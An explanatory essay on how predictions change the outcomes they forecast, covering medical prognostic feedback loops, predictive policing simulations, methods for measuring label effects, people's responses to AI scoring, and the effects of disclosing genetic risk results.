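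These proofs assume a very simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. The paper's simulations produced harmful models without assuming unusually large treatment effects, but they used no data from real patients. In a more complex setting, a model could help some patients and harm others who have the same score, and calibration might look unchanged because the effects cancelled out. The basic situation is still realistic, since doctors treating small-cell lung cancer use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

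Such a rule can also stay in use after the facts that justified it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses it to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. The technology may improve enough to save these patients, but the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

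Doctors can act on a prediction of death without changing whether the patient dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from someone who would have died even with it, the prediction has no effect on survival. In the hospital's records, that death looks the same as one that treatment would have prevented.

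### When patrols change the records

Acting on a prediction can also change what officials record, even if no one else changes their behavior. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. Police patrol those places, find crimes there and add them to the records used for the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California, using an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Given the police records, the algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

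At this stage the algorithm was only reproducing an imbalance already in the records. Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback for each day of 2011. Wherever the algorithm sent patrols, they increased observed crimes by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in the places it was already targeting.

Critics objected that the estimates placed all drug use in people's homes, and that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the feedback result does not depend on where people really use drugs. This is correct, but the result does depend on the 20% increase, which was assumed rather than measured. The simulation also leaves out any crime that patrols deter.

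There is evidence that police records can follow police priorities. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research on New York, where the police changed their strategy in the 1990s and arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. There is less evidence about the software. The Markup (2021) noted that the Oakland study did not use PredPol's predictions, and that independent studies were rare because vendors had not released their raw data. In Los Angeles, experiments comparing algorithm-directed patrols with a control condition found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests. This is evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than existing practice did, but it doesn't show that existing practice was fair.

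Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the problem as an urn of red and black balls. One officer covers two areas, each with its own colour. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of balls is the system's estimate of where crime happens, while the true crime rates never change.

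If the two areas have equal crime rates, the mix of balls settles at an arbitrary split. Starting from one ball of each colour, a long-run split of 90 to 10 is as likely as an even one. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the officer eventually patrols only the second. From an even mix, the second area supplies about 11 of every 21 new balls. This makes the officer slightly more likely to go there next time, and nothing in the model restores the even mix. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimated drug-crime rates for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

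Reports from residents weaken the effect, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and patrol discoveries equal weight, the estimated split of crime between two areas was closer to the true one but still wrong. They could correct it by discarding a larger share of the patrol records from the area with more patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police discard the records of 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In simulations, this brought the estimates close to the true rates.

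The correction assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. Isaac cites a study of Milwaukee which found that minority neighbourhoods made a net 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. The urn model also covers only two areas and ignores deterrence. More recently, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems in Baltimore City* (2026) likewise found that simulated patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

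Better records would solve the urn's problem, because the two areas still have nearly the same amount of crime, but they would not help the punished group in the earlier example, whose risk really has doubled. Records and actual crime can also change at the same time, even in opposite directions, as when patrols deter some crime in an area but record more of what remains. Similarly, if probation officers watch "high-risk" offenders more closely, they will catch more offences, and the tool will look accurate even if the label has changed nobody's behaviour.

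### How to measure a label effect

Nobody can observe the same person both with a label and without it, so researchers have to compare people who differ only in the label. The original theory of performative prediction is not enough for this. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* that it compares models in use with each other and leaves out the case where no model is used.

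Random assignment is the most direct way to measure how using a prediction changes outcomes. Telling courts that randomly chosen defendants are high-risk would be unethical, but researchers can randomise who has access to a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This is much better than comparing outcomes before and after caregivers start using a model, because other policies may also have changed. But it measures only the overall effect of the system, which may help people it flags correctly and harm people it flags wrongly.

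A short trial can also miss much of the effect. In the first worked example, scoring eventually raises the punished group's risk by 20 points, but a trial that ended before any retraining would show an increase of only 10. Results from a trial also don't always apply to people outside it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a German employment service that tests a model in Bavaria and offers training to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. In the worst case, the people in the test make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them wrong. The more people the service assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee about how well the model will work elsewhere.

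In randomised disclosure, researchers score everyone but randomly choose whom to tell. They can then compare pupils who know they scored low with pupils who scored equally low but weren't told. Because the two groups have the same scores, any difference beyond chance comes from the disclosure. Researchers can also tell only the teacher, to separate the effect of the teacher's expectations from that of the pupil's. This method can't measure the effects of anything the institution does to both groups. If the school puts all low-scoring pupils in an easier class, the harm is the same whether or not they know their score, so the comparison won't show it. Some pupils may also find out their score anyway, and it may be wrong to withhold a score that would help them.

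In a cut-off comparison, which requires no experiment, researchers compare nearly identical people on either side of a line, such as the 50% at which OxRec's "high" label begins. If reoffending jumped from 42% to 45% at that line, the label would be the likely cause. Officers can depart from the tool, so some people above the line would not be treated as high-risk. If crossing the line raised the share treated as high-risk by 60 percentage points, and affected reoffending in no other way, that treatment would have raised reoffending by 3 / 0.6, or 5 percentage points, among the people whose treatment changed.

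This comparison fails if officers adjust their answers to push certain people over the line, because the people on the two sides are then no longer alike. It also fails if some other rule starts at the same score. Even when it works, it covers only borderline cases, and a "high" label might do more damage to someone whose true risk is 5% than to someone near the line. A judge who sees the percentage and ignores the label may treat 49% and 50% alike, in which case sentences won't jump at the cut-off even if scores strongly affect them. Researchers couldn't use the method at all in the example where an arbitrary label lasts, because everyone's predicted risk is 20% or 60%, which leaves nobody near the cut-off.

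All three methods can mislead if the label changes what officials record. Suppose researchers randomly gave some judges access to risk scores, and the police kept a closer watch on the people those judges treated as high-risk. The police would catch more of them reoffending, and the experiment would appear to show a harmful effect even if they reoffended no more than anyone else. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of offending that doesn't depend on whom the police are watching, such as a confidential survey.

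## How people respond when a machine predicts or judges them

People who know that a machine is predicting or judging them may change their behaviour before any institution acts on the result. Suppose software predicts that a new employee will quit within a year. If she hears about it, she may conform to the prediction by losing interest in the job and leaving, or defy it by staying to prove the software wrong. A job applicant who expects such software may game it by leaving two short jobs off his CV, which changes the software's input but not how likely he is to quit. He may also avoid the software by applying somewhere else. Gaming usually makes scores less informative, and avoiding removes people from the records.

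### Giving up a guaranteed dollar

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people choose differently when they believe an AI has already predicted their choice. Its four online studies, with 1,305 participants, used versions of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in the philosophy of rational choice. The participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, and the participant doesn't know what the AI predicted.

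| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Causal reasoning favors taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in Box B, and taking both pays $1 more than taking only Box B whatever the AI predicted. Under evidential reasoning, people treat their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both will usually find it empty.

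In Study 1, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, giving up a sure dollar, when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In Study 2, with 601 people, 42 to 45% took only Box B with the AI, compared with 15% with a random device. Some of the AI group first chatted with a chatbot that asked about their decisions and ended by saying it knew what they would do, but this made no significant difference. Across both studies, about 43% of people gave up the dollar with the AI and about 18% with a random device, an odds ratio of 3.39.

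Naito and Shirado describe over 40% of participants as treating the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. This overstates the AI's effect, which is about 25 percentage points, because about 18% also took only one box when nothing had predicted their choice. Similarly, only part of the reported 10.7 to 42.9% loss of earnings is due to the AI, because the loss is measured against a group in which everyone takes both boxes.

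Participants in Study 2 thought the AI would guess their choice about 62% of the time, though nobody had told them how accurate it was. Even under evidential reasoning, that isn't accurate enough to justify taking only Box B, which would be worth $1.86 on average (0.62 × $3), compared with $2.14 for both boxes ($1 + 0.38 × $3). The AI would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for Box B alone to be worth more. People who took only Box B didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than the others did, so their stated beliefs don't fully explain their choices.

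Some participants' comments suggest another motive for taking only Box B. A few said they expected the AI to predict the cautious choice of taking both boxes, so they did the opposite. If they were right about the prediction, they got nothing, because Box B is empty when the AI predicts that someone will take both. People can therefore take only Box B because they defer to the AI or because they are trying to outwit it.

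Study 3 gave 303 people three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will interview elsewhere. The candidate must decide whether to turn down an interview with an equally attractive company. Across the three situations, people made this kind of sacrifice in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. Human experts' predictions therefore had this effect too, and more strongly than the AI's.

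In Study 4, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and saw the result after each. The AI always predicted "only B" for about half of them and "both" for the rest. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI's predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both". Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took it alone got nothing, and many switched to taking both. They might have switched just as fast if a random device had kept leaving the box empty, but the study didn't test this. Some of the AI's influence seemed to persist, since 30.6% still took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in Study 2's single round with a random device. Belief in the AI's accuracy rose by about one point per round in this group and fell slightly faster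 in the other group.

The effects in these studies came from what people believed about the AI and, in Study 4, from payoffs tied to its supposed predictions; no AI actually predicted anyone's behaviour. Participants chose before they knew what the AI had supposedly predicted in that round, and nobody put them in a category such as "high risk". The studies therefore show that believing in a predictor can change a choice worth a few dollars, but not that people who are told they are high-risk become riskier.

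### Defying a prediction

People can defy a prediction more deliberately if they know what it is. Psychologists use "reactance" to mean the discomfort people feel when something threatens their freedom, which can drive them to do the opposite of what is expected. Gorny, Groos and Strobel looked for reactance to real predictions in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (2024). Each of their 754 participants had 200 points, worth £2, and decided how many to give to a stranger. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age, education and income to predict whether each participant would give a quarter of the points or less, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

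The researchers told everyone that the model was 85% more accurate than a random guess. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 33% for picking one of the three ranges at random. But about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been more accurate.

Gorny and colleagues expected people who saw their prediction to move away from it, but found no significant effect in their main test. However, people who saw a prediction directly from the AI gave an average of 31% of their points, compared with 36% among people who saw none. This could be a mild form of defiance, but another group's results make that doubtful. The researchers told this group that they would not see a prediction because a human expert had found the tool unhelpful. People in this group gave only about 29%, although they had no prediction to defy.

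The best evidence of defiance comes from people who scored above the median on a questionnaire about reactance. Among them, those who saw a prediction gave, on average, about 3.8 percentage points less than the range it named. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated. If predictions provoke some people and leave others indifferent, that would explain why the average effect was so small.

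Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment in which people chose between pairs of card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. They went against the predictions more often when the researchers described the test as moderately or highly accurate than when they described it as inaccurate. Participants received a flat payment, so going against a prediction did not reduce their pay.

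Defiance is most likely when people know exactly what a machine has predicted, feel that the prediction threatens their freedom, and can easily act differently. Many risk predictions don't meet the last condition. For example, a borrower who is angry about a prediction of default still needs money to repay the loan.

### Accepting a machine's description

People may need to find a prediction believable before they conform to it. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest. The predictions supposedly came from astrology, a personality test, or an AI that had analysed their play in an investment game. Participants found the AI's predictions more valid than the astrological ones and about as valid as those from the personality test. People who believed the astrology also tended to believe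 the AI, and there was no clear evidence that more reflective thinkers were harder to convince.

In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee et al., 2024), participants found negative predictions much less believable than positive ones, rating their validity 1.19 points lower on a seven-point scale. People may therefore find a label such as "high risk" harder to accept than a compliment, which would limit how much the label could harm them by changing what they believe about themselves. But Lee and colleagues measured only belief. They proposed an experiment to test whether such predictions become self-fulfilling, but did not run it.

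Research on online adverts has tested whether a flattering label can change behaviour. Summers, Smith and Reczek argue in *An Audience of One* (2016) that an advert can act as a label if people know that the advertiser chose it because of their browsing. In one of their experiments, 188 students spent ten minutes online and then saw the same advert for an invented restaurant serving "sophisticated" American food (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, 2016). The researchers told some students that the advert reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected facts such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students who thought it reflected their browsing were more likely to say it implied that they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon.

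In another experiment, people became more likely to donate to an environmental cause after seeing an advert for an environmentally friendly product that was supposedly chosen for them based on their browsing. This is stronger evidence of a change in self-image than the coupon result, because the advert was not a request for donations. But the label had to be plausible. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people who weren't interested in the outdoors.

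In the restaurant experiment, the advert wasn't based on the students' browsing, so a label can have an effect without a real basis. Labels seem to work by strengthening something people already half believe about themselves. If risk labels work the same way, a false one would most affect people who already doubted themselves. These results don't show whether such changes last.

Machines can also label people's emotions. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) surveyed 188 people, many of whom expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively. People who use such systems are often less trusting. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), participants saw an AI analysis of the emotions in their own messages. Over half liked the system, but some disregarded the analysis because it didn't match what they felt. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatches, found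 that users who were certain about their feelings trusted themselves over the watch, but readings that suggested they were doing worse than they thought sometimes worried them.

Self-perception theory helps explain this difference. According to a review, *The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD*, the theory holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, especially when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous. Someone who is clearly furious knows it without checking a watch, but someone who feels vaguely uneasy may accept a reading of "stressed".

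People can also accept a description of themselves as an ideal without thinking it is accurate. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote participants' accounts of their situations in more positive terms. On average, their ratings of how well the text matched their current self fell by 1.29 points on a five-point scale, though the text came closer to the self they wanted to be. They then edited it to tone down the optimism. A chatbot has more chances than a single score to influence how someone describes their situation. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes someone who tells a chatbot about an uncomfortable conversation at work. If the chatbot replies that she was brave, she may start to think so too.

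All these studies rely heavily on what people report. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* points out that someone may adopt an AI's description of an emotion without feeling that emotion any more strongly. Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. Brotzeller addresses this problem in a dissertation on how people's self-image changes after feedback that contradicts it. The donations in the advert experiment are more convincing than questionnaire answers because they required people to do something.

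### Adapting to the scorer

A person can adapt to a scoring system without accepting any of its scores or labels as true. Computer scientists study this as "strategic classification". An institution scores people by a rule, people spend effort or money to change the traits it measures, and the institution looks for a rule that still works after they change.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer, with skill levels spread evenly from 0 to 100. The employer wants to hire the 400 people with a skill level of at least 60. It gives a test that measures skill perfectly unless an applicant buys coaching, which raises the score but not the skill. Coaching costs $100 per point and the job is worth $1,000 to each applicant, so people will pay for up to 10 extra points.

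| Cut-off | Who buys coaching | Who is hired |
|---|---|---|
| 60, no coaching available | Nobody | 400 people, all qualified |
| 60 | People with skills from 50 to 60 | 500 people, 100 of them unqualified |
| 70 | People with skills from 60 to 70 | 400 people, all qualified |

The employer gets the right 400 people again by raising the cut-off to 70. But 100 of them have now paid an average of $500 each for coaching, or $50,000 in total, to get a job they would have gotten without paying if coaching couldn't raise scores.

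Now suppose half the applicants can buy coaching for $50 per point. They will pay for up to 20 extra points, so with a cut-off of 70 they need a skill of only 50, while everyone else needs 60. Raising the cut-off to 80 shuts out qualified people who must pay full price. No single cut-off selects the right people from both groups, because the score now partly measures who can get cheap coaching. This would be less of a problem if the coaching taught the skill itself, since the higher scores would then be accurate.

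*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model of software that allocates something based on its readings of people's emotions. People in the model may try to manipulate those readings. A stronger AI is not always better for society in this model, and noise in the algorithm can make monitoring employees with AI more profitable. One plausible reason is that people have more to gain from faking an emotion when the software's reading counts for more.

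People can adapt to a scoring rule without knowing what it is, and they may be wrong about what it rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, mostly about applying for jobs or college. In one study, 513 people imagined that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those who imagined an AI assessor rated their own approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who imagined a human one. They also believed more strongly that their assessor valued analytical qualities.

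Other experiments in the series suggest that this belief causes the difference. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider whether the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the participants presented themselves much as they would to a human. Participants who were asked why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human assessor.

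Goergen and colleagues also asked some people to describe themselves with no assessment at all, to see which assessor got more candid answers. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. That figure should be treated with caution because the cut-off is invented. People also answered the two surveys at least four days apart, so some would have moved above or below 6 by chance.

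The effect also appeared when the researchers advertised a real job to freelancers. Those who expected an AI assessor described themselves as slightly more analytical (4.41 against 4.02), though the assignment was not fully random. Telling people that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis concludes that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". The studies don't establish that, because they measured how people presented themselves, and someone can claim to be analytical but still rely on intuition.

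Students who worry about AI-text detectors may have to adapt their writing to avoid a false accusation. These detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text, partly from how predictable the wording is, and they sometimes flag work that a student wrote alone. Journalists have described students who run their own essays through a detector before handing them in, reword whatever it flags, and record their screens as proof that they wrote the text. These reports don't show how common these precautions are.

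An honest student who rewords an essay is in the same position as the qualified applicants who had to pay for coaching. The rewording takes time, may make the essay worse, and only gets the student the result an accurate detector would have given anyway. Students who did use AI can reword their essays too, which makes the detector less useful to teachers. Avoiding formal phrasing for long enough may also change how students write when nobody is checking.

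People are most tempted to game a score when a lot depends on it, they think they know what it rewards, and they can easily change the inputs. Rewording an essay or a job application is easy, but changing a criminal record is not. Laws that require organisations to disclose their use of AI can encourage gaming, because people who know that an AI is assessing them can adapt to it. Telling them more about how it works could correct their mistaken beliefs, but could also show them what to fake.

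### Staying away from the machine

Some people would rather avoid the machine. One participant in Naito and Shirado's third study wouldn't want to work for a company that used AI to guess whether candidates were interviewing elsewhere. *The Data-Expectation Gap* cites earlier research in which some people stopped using a stress tracker because its readings didn't match how they felt. In both cases, people distrusted the machine and could avoid it by working elsewhere or taking the device off, whereas a defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores.

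If the people who give up a stress tracker are the ones it misreads, the remaining users will make it look more accurate than it is. Similarly, an employer whose hiring software puts off good candidates will have no record of how they would have performed.

There is little evidence about how often job seekers avoid being assessed by AI. In Goergen and colleagues' test with freelancers, the job with an AI assessor attracted 148 usable applications, compared with 130 for the job with a human assessor. The test wasn't designed to measure avoidance, but there was no sign that freelancers avoided the AI assessor.

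## What genetic test results do to the people who receive them

An employer's software estimates what people are like from their behaviour, but a genetic test seems to measure it directly from their bodies. A laboratory checks a sample of DNA for variants, the places where one person's DNA differs from another's, and reports what they predict. A single variant can greatly change the risk of some diseases. For most traits, thousands of variants each make a tiny difference, and a polygenic score combines these into one number.

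### Why a result from DNA can seem final

People often assume that a living thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is, though few can say what this nature consists of. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* (2021) explains that people treat genes as this inner nature because they think of genes as present from conception and largely unchanging. Genetic essentialism is the tendency to treat a trait with a genetic cause as fixed, inborn and defining. The psychologists Ilan Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine divided it into four beliefs in *Genetic Essentialism* (2011).

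Most genetic variants only change the odds of developing a condition, though the one that causes Huntington's disease makes it nearly certain. Some people believe that anyone with the gene for a condition will develop it. *Implicit Essentialism* (Gould and Heine, 2012) found that people sorted words faster when the task paired genes with fate than when it opposed them. Believing in a genetic cause can also make people feel less in control. *Pygmalion in the genes?* (Matthews, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which researchers led people to believe they had a genetic risk. People who thought they had a gene for alcoholism felt less able to control their drinking, and people who thought they were predisposed to depression felt less able to cope with its symptoms.

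People also tend to attribute a genetic trait to one specific cause and neglect the others. In another experiment that Matthews and colleagues describe, medical students who saw genetic information about obesity were less likely to recommend weight loss and exercise to virtual patients. Journalists make a similar mistake when they report that a gene called DRD4 strongly influences novelty-seeking, since Gould and Heine point out that the measured relationship is weak.

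Another belief is that people who share a genetic cause are all alike and clearly different from everyone else. This belief does not fit polygenic scores, because they vary continuously and two people can get the same score from quite different variants. The belief is also a poor guide to comparisons between populations. Matthews and colleagues cite a height score, based on people of European ancestry, that wrongly predicted that Africans would be shorter than Europeans.

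Finally, people may think that whatever is genetic is natural and therefore acceptable. They may then blame others less for being heavy, but they may also see no reason to change a social ranking that seems to follow from genes.

People have long used heredity to justify rank. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton found that eminent men tended to have eminent relatives, and concluded that their ability was inherited. But eminent families also pass on money, schooling and connections. Galton later coined the word "eugenics" for improving the population through selective breeding. In 1927 the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded". The Court based its decision partly on the officials' claim that her mother and baby daughter were feeble-minded too.

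### Results that ignored people's genes

If people who know they have a risky variant do worse than people who know they don't, the cause could be the variant or the knowledge. *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald et al., 2019) separated the two by assigning results at random. The researchers tested everyone's DNA, then told each person they had either a "high-risk" or a "protected" result for obesity, so some people got a true result and others a false one.

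In the first experiment, 116 people got a genetic test result about their capacity for exercise and then ran. People told they were at high risk gave up sooner than those told they were protected. They also moved less air through their lungs and had a lower peak ratio of carbon dioxide breathed out to oxygen taken in. The result also affected how hard the exercise felt.

In the second experiment, 107 people got a result about how easily they felt full, and then ate. The result changed how full they felt and their level of a hormone that signals fullness. In both experiments, people changed in the direction their result predicted.

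Because Turnwald and colleagues knew each participant's real genotype, they could compare the effect of the gene with the effect of the result the participant was given. The result had the larger effect on some outcomes but not all. A single common variant usually has very little effect on something as complex as fitness, so the experiments do not show that beliefs matter more than everything people inherit.

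Differences in effort may partly explain the effects on breathing. People who push themselves less breathe less hard and stop earlier, which lowers their peak readings. Effort is less likely to explain the effect on the hormone, since people cannot decide to release more of it.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that a genetic label can have an effect of its own, but only about 55 people per experiment received each result, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Participants also had their supposed risk in mind during the task, whereas someone who learned the same result from a website might have forgotten it by their next run.

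### Memory and the Alzheimer's gene

Some evidence suggests that learning a genetic result can affect people months later. A variant called APOE ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance* (Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues, 2014) reports on 144 healthy people aged 52 to 89, 50 of whom carried the variant. About half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers had learned their result from a genetic counsellor, on average about eight months earlier. The person who tested their memory did not know who carried the variant or who had been told.

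In one test, participants heard two short stories containing 50 ideas in total and repeated what they could remember. Their average scores were:

| | Did not know their result | Knew their result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 31.9 | 22.9 | −9.0 |
| Non-carriers | 28.4 | 25.6 | −2.8 |

After half an hour, carriers who knew their result remembered 17.7 ideas, compared with 28.1 for carriers who didn't. Carriers who knew also rated their memory lower on one of the questionnaire's scales. Non-carriers who knew rated theirs higher on several scales, but knowing their result did not improve their performance.

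People were not randomly assigned to learn their result. Most of those who knew it had joined a study that offered it, while most of the others had never been offered it. People who accept such an offer may already be worried about their memory. Non-carriers who knew their result also remembered 2.8 fewer ideas than those who didn't, although that difference could be due to chance. If whatever caused it affected carriers equally, the bad news itself would account for only 6.2 of the 9.0 fewer ideas that carriers who knew their result remembered.

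Even that may be too high. Carriers who didn't know their result had the best average score of the four groups, and rated their memory more highly than non-carriers who didn't know theirs. Lineweaver and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect a sampling bias. Only 23 people in each group of carriers took the story test, so a few people with unusually good memories could have widened the gap. Knowing the result had no significant effect on scores in a visual memory test, in which participants redrew a complicated figure.

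If the effect is real, a doctor might take a carrier's low score as an early sign of dementia, when part of the cause was that the carrier expected to do badly. Checking whether the news had upset people might not reveal the problem. In an earlier randomised trial, people who learned their APOE result were no more depressed or anxious over the following year than people who didn't. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a systematic review from 2016, describes only one study that tested memory, and that study's results match those of Lineweaver and colleagues.

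### Trials in which the news changed little

Larger trials have looked at whether genetic results change people's habits. A smoker who learns of a genetic risk of lung cancer might be frightened into quitting, or might decide that the disease is inevitable and keep smoking. The news might also make little difference, as is often true of other risk information.

The evidence mostly supports the last of these. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials that gave some people a DNA-based estimate of their risk of a disease they could help prevent. The estimates had no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise. They also had no effect on drinking, motivation to change, depression or anxiety.

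The result for exercise was close to zero, at −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.08. The result for smoking was less certain. The odds of quitting were 0.92 times those in the comparison groups, but the interval ran from 0.63 to 1.35, so the trials could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Hollands and colleagues rated the evidence as mostly low-quality. Another review from the same year, *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders on motivation*, also found no evidence of better diet or more exercise.

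An average effect near zero could result from opposite effects cancelling out, if bad news discourages some people and good news encourages others. Hollands and colleagues therefore compared people who learned that they had a risky variant with people who learned that they didn't, and found no clear evidence that the two results affected behaviour differently. This makes large opposite effects less likely, although the comparison used only some of the data.

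More recent trials have tested polygenic scores. Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, randomly assigned 3,177 Finnish adults to receive a report on their risk of diabetes and heart disease based either on ordinary factors such as weight, blood pressure and smoking, or on those factors plus polygenic scores. About eleven weeks later, the two groups reported almost the same habits. People given the genetic information reported an average of 2.88 alcoholic drinks a week and the others 2.74, and both groups averaged 3.51 on a five-point scale of how much fruit and vegetables they ate. Among those who answered a later survey, 19 of 216 people with the genetic information had sought medical advice because of their report, compared with 17 of 205 without it.

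Only 1,200 of the participants returned the survey about their habits, and people who ignored their report may also have ignored the survey. Every participant learned their risk in some form, so the trial tested the effect of adding genetic information, not the effect of a "high-risk" label.

Some trials have found benefits. *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention* (2025) describes a 948-person trial of giving people information about their genetic risk of melanoma. The information did not change how much sun people got over the following year, but it reduced their risk of sunburn by 28%. *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score* reports on interviews with 18 people who had received a score for prostate cancer. They described little short-term effect on their feelings.

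These findings are compatible with the experiments on running and eating, because giving up on a hard run takes one decision, while changing a diet takes many. A person can also feel discouraged during a test and still live much as before. But the trials suggest that a bad genetic result doesn't usually lead people to abandon healthy habits. Researchers in Japan are now studying the question in workers who asked to know their genetic risk of stroke. According to *Study Profile of the Iwate PGS Assessment and Risk Communication (PARC) Study*, they recruited 2,088 people and randomly chose which group would receive a report, so that they could compare the two groups' behaviour in follow-up surveys.

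### Genetic scores for schooling and intelligence

People can now buy a genetic score for intelligence for less than $10. Matthews (2024), in *The Geneticization of Education and Its Bioethical Implications*, describes companies that sell reports on intelligence, reading, mathematics and educational attainment (the number of years of schooling a person completes). The reports typically show customers their position on a bell curve. A poor score for intelligence may be harder to act on than a poor score for heart disease, which comes with advice about exercise and diet.

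Researchers build these scores by searching the DNA of large numbers of people for variants that are slightly more common among those with more schooling. In 2013, a study of 126,559 people found three such variants. By 2022, a study of about three million had found nearly 4,000, which together explained up to 16% of the variation in years of schooling. Scores for other abilities are less accurate. Matthews gives estimates from under 3% to about 10% for IQ, and under 4% for mathematics.

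These percentages can be turned into something easier to interpret. Imagine a person whose score is lower than 90% of other people's, and suppose that scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve. The chance that this person still turns out above average is:

| Variation explained by the score | Chance of an above-average outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 4% | 40% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 16% | 29% |

Even with the best genetic score for schooling, more than a quarter of the people near the bottom would be wrong to conclude that they will get less schooling than average. The score is still informative about groups. Matthews points out that a family's social and economic position predicts schooling about as well, though it too is a poor guide to what any one child will do.

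The scores are generally less accurate for people who differ from the participants in the original studies, most of whom had European ancestry. Accuracy also varies with age and wealth among people of the same ancestry. A company that gives every customer the same kind of bell curve may therefore be selling some customers much less accurate predictions than others.

A genetic variant can also predict schooling without making anyone better at learning. In 1972, the sociologist Christopher Jencks gave the example of a country that refused to send red-haired children to school, where genes for red hair would predict poor reading. Schools could create a similar association if they gave easier work to pupils with low polygenic scores and those pupils then left school earlier.

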